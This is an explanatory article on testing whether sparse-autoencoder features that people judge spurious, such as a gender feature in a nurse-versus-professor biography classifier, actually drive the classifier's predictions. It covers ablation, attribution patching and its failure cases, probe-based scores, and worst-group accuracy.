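# Testing whether a feature judged spurious drives a model's predictions

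## What is claimed when a feature is called irrelevant to a task?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Researchers often build one by fitting a small decision rule on top of a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Classifiers of every kind tend to pick up properties that merely accompany the right answer in the training data. In a well-known example, a network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so the network may call a cow in a desert a camel. The background is a spurious signal, and the shape of the animal, which the developer meant the network to use, is the intended signal.

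One way to deal with the problem is to look inside the network. Interpretability researchers can break a model's internal state into thousands of components, called features, many of which a person can name. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the features behind a classifier's decisions and switches off those they judge irrelevant to the task. SHIFT therefore depends on judgments of irrelevance. Each such judgment combines several claims, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

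### Nurses and professors

The standard test case uses 397,340 short biographies, covering 28 occupations, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected from a public archive of web pages for *Bias in Bios*. Each biography opens with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers removed that sentence, so the classifier has to predict Nancy's occupation from the rest, which covers her graduation from Lehigh University and her experience in patient support and diabetes. They inferred gender from the pronouns, which allows only two values, and they acknowledge that this leaves some people out.

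They also tried deleting first names and words like "she", "his" and "mrs". The classifiers still identified people's occupations correctly at different rates for men and women, and the gaps were still correlated with the gender imbalance in each occupation. Evidently, words that nobody would think to delete also reveal gender, which is a good reason to look for it in the model's internals.

Marks and colleagues drew two subsets from this collection. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts the answer exactly as well as profession does. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. Each of these four combinations is called a group.

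The classifier trains only on the ambiguous set, where the rule "women are nurses, men are professors" scores 100%, as does a rule that detects the profession itself. On the balanced set, the gender rule drops to 50% because it misclassifies every male nurse and female professor. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it does worst, is zero.

Real classifiers usually rely partly on profession and partly on gender. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) point out that a classifier's accuracies on the two can average at most 75% on the balanced set, because profession and gender call for opposite answers in half of the examples and no single output can match both. Relying more on one signal therefore means relying less on the other.

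SHIFT is not allowed to use the labels of the balanced set. A comparison method that has information the tested method lacks, such as these labels, is called a skyline, and it gives an idea of how much improvement was possible. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for comparing tools that extract features, now uses the same pair of professions as a benchmark item.

### From activations to a labelled feature

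At each of its layers, a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). To build the nurse classifier, Marks and colleagues averaged one layer's activations over all the tokens of a biography and fitted a logistic regression to the result. The regression multiplies each average by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability that the person is a nurse. A classifier added to a model in this way is called a linear classification head. Researchers call the same kind of classifier a linear probe when they fit it only to find out what information the activations hold, such as whether they reveal gender.

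The single numbers in an activation list rarely mean anything to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list in more readable terms. For an activation vector $x$ it gives

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction of length one, and $f_i(x)$ is the non-negative strength of that direction on the current input. A feature is one such direction together with its strength on each input. The vector $b$ is a bias that is the same for every input, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the sum misses. Training penalises large errors, and it also penalises non-zero strengths so that only a few features are active at a time.

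For Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries. In the next-to-last layer, about 61 features are active on an average token, and together they account for 88% of the variance in the activations. The remaining 12% is in the error term, which the classification head also receives, even though nobody can say what it represents.

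People name the SAE's features after training, which makes no reference to nurses, professors or gender. Marks and colleagues looked up each feature on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the texts on which a feature is strongest and the output words it makes more likely. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née", so they interpreted it as a gender feature and removed it. They kept another that was active on "nurse" and "RN". A reader's description of a feature from such evidence is the feature's label, and the decision to keep or remove the feature based on that label is the relevance judgment.

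Language models can also judge what a feature relates to. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the five text excerpts, from 10,000 samples of web text, on which a feature was strongest, along with the five tokens the feature promoted most. They asked the model to score how closely the feature related to each concept, from 0 to 4.

Whoever writes a feature's label bases it on a few of the feature's strongest activations on general text. Applying the label to weaker activations is extrapolation, and the label can be written without looking at the nurse classifier. Marks and colleagues noticed that their annotators tended to name a topic, such as politics, when the texts actually shared a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. They acknowledge that labels may vary with the annotator and the task.

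### Three claims in one verdict

Someone who calls the "husband" and "née" feature spurious is claiming that it represents something about women and that a classifier of professions ought not to depend on it. Usually they also mean that the classifier uses it to classify a biography as a nurse's. A person could accept any one of these three claims and reject the other two.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, draw similar distinctions across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. They separate whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the task, whether its format is one that later processing can read, and whether the system uses it. In their example, a rat is looking for food in a maze. Its brain may hold detailed, easily readable information about the texture of the walls that plays no part in where the rat goes.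 Wall texture is no use for finding the food, but it becomes useful once the rat wants to climb out.

A feature's label is a claim about what the feature represents. If the feature is strong on "née", women's names and "her husband", and weak elsewhere, it carries information about gender. Some philosophers would require more than this for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 criteria, one of which is that the system must use the information to perform the task in question. In that stricter sense, no label could establish representation without an experiment. The weaker sense is more convenient here because it separates the information a feature carries from what the classifier does with it.

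Researchers test whether the classifier uses a feature by intervening on it. In the basic intervention, called ablation, the experimenter runs the model on a biography but replaces the feature's strength with zero or its average, then checks how the output changes. An internal component's indirect effect is the change in a chosen output when that component takes another value and the input stays the same. Because there are so many features, researchers often estimate all the effects at once from gradients, a shortcut called attribution patching.

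If zeroing the "née" feature lowers the probability of "nurse", then the output depends on the feature's direction, whatever it is called. But even a large effect does not show that the direction represents gender, since it might represent something correlated with gender, such as a style of writing about family life.

**Whether the task should depend on it.** This is a decision about the task, and no measurement of the network can settle it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, looked at what researchers mean by "spurious" in 287 papers. Statisticians have a definite meaning for the word, a correlation that is not causal, but only 12 of the papers appealed to causation. The commonest complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would fail on new data. Another 104 called it irrelevant to the task, 80 called it harmful, and 53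 objected that a human would not rely on it. (Some papers gave more than one of these reasons.)

In the biography case, these reasons can support different decisions. If the classifier will run on ordinary biographies from a country where most nurses are women, gender predicts the profession quite well on new data, and a classifier that drops it may lose some accuracy. The objection that the classifier treats male nurses unfairly is just as strong as before. So two annotators could agree that a feature tracks gender and still disagree about removing it, because one worries about accuracy on new data and the other about fairness.

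Marks and colleagues object to an unintended signal because nobody intended it, however well it predicts. Their ambiguous set fits this position, because gender is a perfect predictor there and the developer still wants it removed.

The intended task can also change while the biographies stay the same. When Karvonen and colleagues trained classifiers on Pythia-70M, the classifiers depended mostly on gender, and the researchers removed gender features to improve sorting by profession. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the classifiers depended mostly on profession, and the researchers removed profession features to improve sorting by gender. A feature for nursing words is therefore an intended signal when sorting by profession and a spurious one when sorting by gender.

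### Why correlation does not show use

Checking whether the feature is active on nurses and inactive on professors cannot replace the intervention. On the ambiguous set, a good gender feature and a good profession feature will both pass this check. The problem also extends beyond this dataset. Pythia-70M had already learned to predict pronouns before anyone trained a nurse classifier on it, so it very likely tracks gender in a biography anyway. The feature's activity will correlate with the answer whether the classification head gives that direction a large weight or almost none.

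Probing experiments show that a model can encode a feature that doesn't help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the models' sentence representations with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and was about as accurate on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When the researchers used random vectors instead, accuracy fell to little more than 60%.

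In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from the activations of BERT, a language model that fills in words from their context, and measured the effect on its predictions. A probe could tell from the activations, with 85% accuracy, whether a word began a phrase. The researchers then deleted every direction that such a probe could use, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When they masked the word in the input, the same deletion lowered accuracy by just under one percentage point. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas deleting the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%. Across the six properties they tried, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much a removal would harm BERT's predictions.

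### The four cases

A relevance judgment and a measured effect can combine in four ways.

| | Ablation changes predictions a lot | Ablation changes almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged irrelevant** (e.g. "née", "husband") | The classifier depends on gender | The feature tracks gender, but the classifier appears not to need it |
| **Judged relevant** (e.g. "nurse", "RN") | The classifier depends on nursing vocabulary, as intended | The intended signal is there, but the classifier appears not to need it |

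SHIFT searches for features that a reader judges irrelevant and that have a large effect. If the "née" feature pushes biographies towards "nurse", ablating it should help female professors whom the head misclassified as nurses. It should do little for male nurses, since the feature was hardly active on their biographies. The head's errors on male nurses must come from elsewhere, perhaps from features for male names, so successfully removing one feature still leaves much of the problem.

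When a gender feature has a negligible effect on the classifier's predictions, its label may still be correct, and so may the decision to keep gender out of the task. But the claim that the classifier relies on this spurious feature is false, or at least unproven, and removing the feature gains nothing. The classifier may still use gender, because a second feature may carry the same information.

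A large effect from a feature labeled "nursing" is what the developer hoped for, provided that the label is accurate. But suppose the feature activates strongly on "RN" and more weakly on women's first names. If the top excerpts show only "RN", the developer will miss the feature's partial dependence on gender.

If the nursing feature has almost no effect, the classifier may have learned very little about the profession. This could happen because gender alone was enough for a perfect score on the ambiguous set.

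Calling a feature irrelevant to a task does not mean predicting that its effect on the model will be small. If someone calls the "née" feature irrelevant and then measures a large effect, they have found a fault in the classifier, and the measurement is consistent with the feature's label. The two conflict when ablation changes the predictions for different biographies than the label implies. For example, if switching off the "née" feature mostly changed the predictions for men who work in hospitals, the label would be wrong or incomplete, or the ablation would be disturbing something besides the feature.

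## How is a feature's effect on a prediction measured?

Placing a feature in one of the four cases requires measuring how much the model's output depends on it. An intervention such as ablation measures this exactly. But a single SAE can have over a hundred thousand features, so researchers usually estimate all the effects with a method that takes less compute, then run the intervention on a few features. The estimates are mostly good, but some features with large effects get estimates near zero. If a spurious feature is among them, a person may never review it.

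### The exact quantity

Let $m(x)$ be an output of interest on the input $x$, such as a classifier's score for "nurse", and let $a$ be the value of some internal component, such as a feature's strength. The indirect effect of changing $a$ to $a'$ is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a')) - m(x).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a = a')$ means that the experimenter overwrites the component with $a'$ mid-run, and the model then recomputes everything that depends on the component. The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, where it means the part of an input's influence that passes through an intermediate variable.

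The replacement value $a'$ can come from a second input. Marks and colleagues use the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", with $m$ as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They run the model on "The teacher" but overwrite one component with its value from "The teachers". If $m$ rises a lot, the model relies on that component to predict the verb.

A nurse's biography has no natural counterpart that differs only in gender, so Marks and colleagues use the ablation form for single inputs, $m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)) - m(x)$. Zeroing an SAE feature subtracts $f_i(x)\,v_i$ from the activation vector and leaves the other features and the error term unchanged. If the feature was already inactive on the input, zeroing it has no effect. Setting the feature to its average strength instead of zero can change the result.

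Marks and colleagues get one number per feature for a whole dataset by adding up the feature's effects over the tokens of each text and then averaging over texts. Signed effects can cancel in this average. For example, a feature that raises the "nurse" score in half of the biographies and lowers it equally in the other half would appear to have no effect. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reduces this risk by taking the absolute value of each estimate before averaging.

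### Estimating all the effects at once

Measuring every effect exactly takes at least one run of the model per component and per input. Kramár and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron values that one could overwrite on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a straight-line approximation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a).$$

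The gradient $\nabla_a m$ is the rate at which the output changes when the component moves slightly from its original value. Multiplying it by the planned change gives the effect that the change would have if the rate stayed constant. A forward pass on each of the two inputs gives $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all components together, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of features. For ablation to zero, the planned change is $-a$.

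The rate usually doesn't stay constant. Marks and colleagues therefore prefer a method based on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points between the replacement value and the original:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}} = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \nabla_a m\Big|_{a' + \frac{k}{10}(a - a')}\right) \cdot (a' - a).$$

This takes about ten times as much compute. It also has to run separately for components that feed into one another, since changing a feature in an early layer alters the later ones. It was practical for Marks and colleagues because Pythia-70M is small.

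### When the classifier reads the features directly

No approximation is necessary if the classification head sits on the same layer as the SAE. Let $w$ be the head's weights. Substituting the SAE's sum for the averaged activations gives the score that the head converts into a probability:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \bar f_i\,(v_i \cdot w) + \text{terms that do not involve the features},$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average strength over the biography. Each feature contributes its strength times $v_i \cdot w$, the overlap between its direction and the head's weights. Zeroing the feature removes exactly that contribution.

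Suppose that in one biography the "née" feature has an average strength of 2.0 and an overlap of 0.6, and the "RN" feature has a strength of 1.5 and an overlap of 0.8. Each contributes 1.2 to the score. If everything else adds up to −1.0, the score is 1.4, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.80 for "nurse". Without the "née" feature, the score is 0.2 and the probability is 0.55, so the indirect effect is −1.2 on the score and −0.25 on the probability.

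Attribution patching estimates the effect on the score exactly because the score is linear in the feature. It underestimates the drop in probability, giving −0.19, because the logistic curve is flatter at 0.80 than further down. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends partly on which output the researcher chose.

Karvonen and colleagues turn the linear case into a formula for a whole dataset, which they call an attribution score:

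$$I_i = (v_i \cdot w)\,\left(\bar f_i^{\,\text{pos}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{neg}}\right).$$

The second factor is the feature's mean strength on positive examples, here nurses, minus its mean strength on negative examples, here professors. The equation for the score implies that $I_i$ is the amount the feature contributes to the gap between the mean scores of nurses and professors. If the "née" feature averages 1.5 on nurses and 0.1 on professors, its attribution score is 0.6 × (1.5 − 0.1) = 0.84, and zeroing the feature would narrow the gap by that amount.

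Karvonen and colleagues subtract the two means to filter out features that are active on nearly everything. For example, a punctuation feature might have a strength of 3.0 in both professions and an overlap of 0.9. Its attribution score is zero, which is sensible because the feature can't help distinguish nurses from professors. But zeroing it would still lower every biography's score by 2.7, and the classifier would mislabel many nurses as professors. A low attribution score therefore doesn't guarantee that ablation will leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

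You also can't tell from a high attribution score whether a feature is spurious. On the ambiguous set, an "RN" feature with mean strengths of 1.2 and 0.1 would score 0.88, almost the same as "née".

The formula also requires the SAE and the head to share a layer. The original SHIFT experiment used SAEs at many places in Pythia-70M. A feature from an early layer reaches the head only through the later layers, so measuring its effect requires attribution patching or an actual ablation.

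### Where the estimates fail

If one gender feature contributes 9 to a biography's score and everything else contributes −1, the score is 8 and the probability of "nurse" is 0.9997. The logistic curve is almost flat there, so weakening the feature slightly barely changes the probability, and the gradient is close to zero. Removing the feature lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 0.27, and the classifier then predicts "professor". Researchers call such a component saturated.

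| Estimated change in the probability of "nurse" | Ordinary example | Saturated example |
|---|---|---|
| Real ablation | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Attribution patching | −0.19 | −0.003 |
| Average of ten gradients | −0.26 | −0.81 |

Attribution patching misses nearly all of the effect in the saturated example. The ten-point average overestimates it somewhat but would still rank the feature near the top.

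Here the researcher could avoid the trouble by measuring the score instead of the probability, but that doesn't work when the flat curve lies inside the network, as it can in a language model's attention heads. These components set how much each token takes from every earlier token. A head compares a vector called a query with vectors called keys, and a softmax turns the results into shares that sum to one. As Kramár and colleagues point out, when only one key varies, the softmax reduces to the same S-shaped curve as in the example. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, the gradient for that token's key is close to zero, even if replacing the key would redirect its attention entirely.

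Their fix, part of a method they call AtP\*, computes this step exactly. It calculates the attention shares that the replaced query or key would produce, and uses the gradient only from there onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, it removed many of the cases in which a component with a large effect had received a low estimate. But a feature in an early layer can influence queries and keys in many later layers at once, so recomputing a single softmax would correct only part of the error in its estimate.

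AtP\* also addresses cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and through later layers, and these effects may nearly offset each other. If the direct effect is +5.0 and the effect through later layers is −4.6, the total is +0.4. A gradient estimate of −5.0 for the effect through later layers is off by less than 10%, but it makes the estimated total zero. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, compute an estimate for each blocked layer and average the absolute values. This needs one backward pass per layer. It helped with a few neurons whose effects had been greatly underestimated, including two whose direct effects were 5.4 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The method is less useful when effects are averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

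Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate for most SAE features and error terms. Its estimates were too low in the first layer's feed-forward block and in the early stages of the running activation vector that every layer adds to. The ten-point version was much better there.

An early component has more of the network ahead of it, so its effect passes through more curves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give this explanation a more precise form. Write $\delta$ for the change in the component and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to it. The error of attribution patching is then

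$$\mathrm{IE} - \widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \text{a remainder}.$$

The first term measures how much the output curves along the planned change. In the experiments, most of this curvature arose in the network downstream of the component. The curvature at the component itself was almost unrelated to it (correlation 0.04), and corrections based on that local curvature made the estimates worse. Depth did not fully explain which estimates were unreliable. On one task, the unreliable estimates in Pythia-410M were concentrated in layers 11 to 15, which contain the attention heads that perform the task.

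Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the estimate's average error on the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was 4.4 times too small. A researcher who inspected only the top twenty heads by estimated effect would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang therefore compute the curvature term, which takes one more backward pass, and divide its size by the size of the original estimate. In the ordinary example above, this ratio is 0.36, close to the actual relative error of 0.33. In the saturated example it is 4.5, which clearly signals that the estimate is unreliable. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only about a third of the flagged components had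 errors that large.

Adding the curvature term to the estimate often helps as well. On Llama-3.1-8B, in a task where the model has to name the recipient of an object, it cut the error from 20% to 8%, and splitting the correction into five steps cut it to 4%. But on Pythia-410M the single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps brought it down to 18%. In the saturated example, the corrected estimate would be −0.017 instead of −0.003, still nowhere near −0.73. The warning is more dependable than the single-step repair. (These experiments mainly concerned attention heads and neurons, so the error rates may not carry over to SAE features.)

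### Why watching a feature is not enough

All the methods so far use the model's gradients or weights. It would be simpler to record each feature's strength and the model's output on many texts and compare them, but Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such records do not in general determine what an intervention will do. Their result covers every score that depends only on recorded activations and outputs, including correlations, differences between class averages and the coefficients of a fitted probe.

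The core of the proof needs only two prompts. Let their activation vectors be $x_1$ and $x_2$, let $F$ be the function that turns activations into the output, and choose a direction $v$ at right angles to $x_1 - x_2$. Now consider the functions

$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v \cdot (x - x_1).$$

For any number $t$, $F_t$ gives the same outputs as $F$ on both prompts, so every score based on the records is also the same. But pushing the activations along $v$ changes the output of $F_t$ at a rate that differs by $t$ from the rate for $F$. Since $t$ can be any number, the records are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. With more prompts, the argument still applies to any change that is not a combination of the differences among the prompts.

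Guo and colleagues estimate effects within groups of prompts that share a task, an answer and a length, and no group in their evaluation data has more than eleven prompts. The recorded differences within a group therefore span at most ten directions in a space with at least hundreds, and unsurprisingly, nearly all of a typical intervention fell outside them. The theorem describes the data they had, but its force for a very large and varied dataset is less clear, because enough prompts might eventually cover every direction. Guo and colleagues also assume a broad class of functions, and a trained network may belong to a narrower one.

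Correlated features can make a probe misestimate an effect even with unlimited data. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, an activation vector has two coordinates that are always equal, $(X, X)$, and the output is the second coordinate. A probe fitted to the first coordinate has a slope of 1, so it predicts that raising this coordinate by one will raise the output by one. The actual effect is 0 because the output doesn't depend on the first coordinate. A "née" feature and a feature for women's first names could be related in this way. If they always occurred together and the classifier used only the names, a probe on "née" would still predict the classifier's output well.

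### How gradients and probes compare with real ablations

Guo and colleagues then compared predictions with real interventions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model. They assembled 8,828 prompts for eleven tasks, including naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, finding the last letter of a word and adding numbers. The output was the log-probability of the right answer. They selected features with a statistical method that uses only recorded activations and outputs, zeroed each feature individually, and checked whether each prediction had the right sign.

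The gradient prediction is the attribution patching estimate for the prompt in question. The probe prediction starts with a regression of the output on the projection of the last token's activation vector onto the feature's direction. The prediction is the regression's slope multiplied by the change that the ablation makes in that projection.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation with real effect, gradient | Correlation with real effect, probe |
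|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The comparison was planned before the results were known, and the gradient performs better on every model. On the two Gemma models, though, its correlation with the real effects is only about 0.6. For those models, it reliably predicts the direction of an effect but estimates its size less accurately.

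The probe's figures look worse than chance partly because of how Guo and colleagues counted. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt, and they counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. Probes that average over all positions mostly avoid this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient estimate in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the probe. A better probe would therefore get the sign right more than 17–35% of the time, but on three of the four models it might not do much better than chance.

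This result doesn't count against the attribution score of Karvonen and colleagues. Guo and colleagues' probe is separate from the language model whose behaviour it is fitted to predict. The nurse classifier's head is also a linear probe, but its own behaviour is in question, and its weights are the true gradients of its score. The criticism would apply if someone fitted a separate probe for gender and treated its weights as evidence of what the nurse classifier uses.

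Gradient estimates become less accurate as the intervention grows. Guo and colleagues tested them by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. They steered at the last token of the prompt and compared each estimate with the average response to pushing in both directions. For small pushes along the 380 directions with the largest probe coefficients, the gradient always had the right sign and almost exactly the right size. The probe coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large.

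For pushes as large as the feature's maximum strength, the gradient estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the statistically selected features, depending on the model. For pushes five times as large, the share rose to 65% to 74%. The gradient also became less reliable for identifying the feature with the strongest response. It identified the correct feature in all 28 combinations of model and task for small pushes, in 16 at the maximum strength and in 5 at five times the maximum. Choosing at random would be correct in about 3.

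Ablation changes a feature's strength at any token by no more than its strength there, so the breakdown at five times the maximum matters mainly for steering. But the gradient estimate can also be wrong for ablation, as another of Guo and colleagues' small examples shows. A feature has strength 0 half the time and 2 the other half, and the output is the square of the strength divided by four. The average gradient estimate for zeroing the feature is −1, and the probe's estimate is −0.5. Actually ablating the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0 in half of the cases and does nothing in the rest, for an average change of −0.5, which the probe happens to match in this case.

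### Estimate first, then ablate

Kramár and colleagues recommend estimating the effects of all components, then running real interventions in order of estimated size, largest first. They call the second step verification. It easily catches overestimates, because ablating a feature that wrongly looked important shows that its effect is small. Underestimates are harder to catch, because nobody ablates a feature far down the list.

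They offer a statistical check for effects that may have been missed. The researcher repeatedly overwrites random subsets of the remaining components and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the size of any missed effect. The check assumes that effects roughly add up. Zhang and Wang's warning ratio can also flag particular components to examine. In GPT-2, correcting only the flagged attention heads achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

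In SHIFT, the last measurement should ablate all the features judged spurious together, because that is the change the developer intends to make and the features' individual effects may not add up to their combined effect. Guo and colleagues zeroed ten features at once in Gemma-2-9B on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The gradient estimates added up to a rise of 0.48 in the standardised log-probability of "Turkish", but the actual rise was 0.38. An ablation shows how that particular change affects the output, though it can still mislead, for instance when other features carry the same information.

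## Which data and which accuracy figure can expose a spurious feature?

Ablating a feature shows whether the classifier's output depends on it. Testing whether the feature is spurious also requires choosing the right biographies. On the ambiguous set, a gender feature and a nursing feature both push towards the right answer. Removing either can therefore lower accuracy, so a drop on this set is no evidence that the feature is spurious.

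Ordinary test data can fail to expose a spurious feature. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) explains that training and test data often come from one original dataset. Any spurious correlation is then in both, so a model that relies on it still scores well. A useful test of whether a model relies on gender to tell nurses from professors has to include male nurses and female professors, because they are the only cases where gender would predict the wrong profession.

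### Following each group through an ablation

A classifier that uses only gender gets half of the balanced set right and every male nurse and female professor wrong. If a single feature supplies all its gender information, ablating that feature leaves the classifier with no way to tell the biographies apart, so it gives them all the same answer, say "professor". Accuracy then falls from 100% to 0% on female nurses, rises from 0% to 100% on female professors, and doesn't change for men. The average is still 50% and the worst group is still at 0%, even though the prediction changed for every woman in the set.

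A more realistic classifier uses both signals. Let its score be

$$\text{score} = 2g + p + \text{noise},$$

where $g$ is +1 for women and −1 for men, and $p$ is +1 for nurses and −1 for professors. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and stands for everything else in the biography. A positive score means "nurse". Suppose also that two features make up the gender term: a "woman" feature that adds 2 for women and a "man" feature that subtracts 2 for men. These assumptions give the following accuracies.

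| | Original | "Woman" feature removed | Both gender features removed | Profession signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 99.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Male professors | 99.9% | 99.9% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Female professors | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| Male nurses | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| Average, balanced set | 57.9% | 71.0% | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| Average, ambiguous set | 99.9% | 92.0% | 84.1% | 97.7% |

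The last row is badly misleading. On the ambiguous set, removing the gender features lowers accuracy by 16 points, while removing the profession signal lowers it by only 2. A developer who had only this row would keep the gender features and might well discard the profession features.

The four group rows show how removing a feature affects accuracy. Let $y$ be +1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor, so the classifier is right when $y \times \text{score}$ is positive. Removing a feature that contributes $c$ to the score changes this product by $-yc$. On examples where the feature pushed towards the right answer, the product decreases and accuracy can only fall or stay the same, while on examples where it pushed towards the wrong answer, accuracy can only rise or stay the same. A profession feature pushes towards the right answer wherever it is active. A gender feature does so for female nurses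 and male professors, but pushes towards the wrong answer for male nurses and female professors.

The pattern to look for is therefore a gain in the groups where the spurious signal points to the wrong answer, with small losses in the others. How small depends on how well the classifier can manage without gender. The loss is 16 points here because the invented profession signal is weak. If it contributed 2 instead of 1, the loss would be about 2 points. (The argument about signs is exact only if the classification head reads the features directly. An early feature can affect the score in more complicated ways.)

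A general shift in the scores can produce the same pattern. Ablating a feature that raises every biography's score, like the punctuation feature in the earlier example, makes the classifier answer "professor" more often. Accuracy then rises for female professors and falls for female nurses, just as it does when the "woman" feature is ablated. But a general shift also changes accuracy in the same way for male professors and male nurses, while ablating the "woman" feature doesn't affect the men. Distinguishing the two explanations therefore requires accuracy for the male groups as well.

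Some researchers also test on data in which the correlation is reversed, which here would mean only male nurses and female professors. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares training methods on handwritten digits whose line thickness was correlated with the digit during training. Measured by how well the classifier ranks examples of one class above the other, the strongest method improved on ordinary training by 4% when the test data had no such correlation and by about 10% when the correlation was reversed. The reversed set is more sensitive because it leaves out the groups where the shortcut works, but for the same reason it can't show how much accuracy the model loses on those groups when the feature is removed.

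### The accuracy of the worst group

For a set of groups $\mathcal{G}$, worst-group accuracy is

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \mathrm{Acc}_g,$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ is the share of examples in group $g$ that the classifier gets right. The measure became standard in this field through Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They formed one group for each combination of the right answer and a spurious attribute, and trained networks to minimise the loss of whichever group had the highest loss, a method called group DRO.

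Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on a classifier's overall accuracy, whatever the mix of groups. If each group $g$ makes up a proportion $q_g$ of the data, overall accuracy is $\sum_g q_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$, which is never lower than the smallest $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ and equals it if only that group is present. So a classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 84% will be right at least 84% of the time in a new country, whether 5% of the nurses there are men or half are. This assumes that the male nurses in the new country resemble those in the test.

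Average accuracy can hide failures in small groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers to predict hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with gender as the spurious attribute. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose less than one point of average accuracy. On test pictures, ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group. They also tested Waterbirds, which pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. With training stopped early, ordinary training reached 93.8% on average but 6.7% in the worst group, while group DRO reached 93.2% on average and 86.0% in the worst group.

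The accuracy figure has to come from examples the classifier wasn't trained on. When the networks were trained to completion in the ordinary way, they got at least 99.9% of the training examples right even in the worst group, because they could memorise the few exceptions to the spurious pattern.

A set with no exceptions at all, like the biographies' ambiguous set, is even harder. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% on a version of Waterbirds with a 95% correlation between bird and background, and 46.4% when the correlation was 100%. The 46.4% is well above zero, so the networks had still learned something about the birds.

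**Small groups** can make the lowest measured accuracy drop by chance, even when the classifier is equally accurate in every group. If a classifier is right 80% of the time in every group and is tested on 25 examples from each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 72% with four groups and about 58% with 100 groups.

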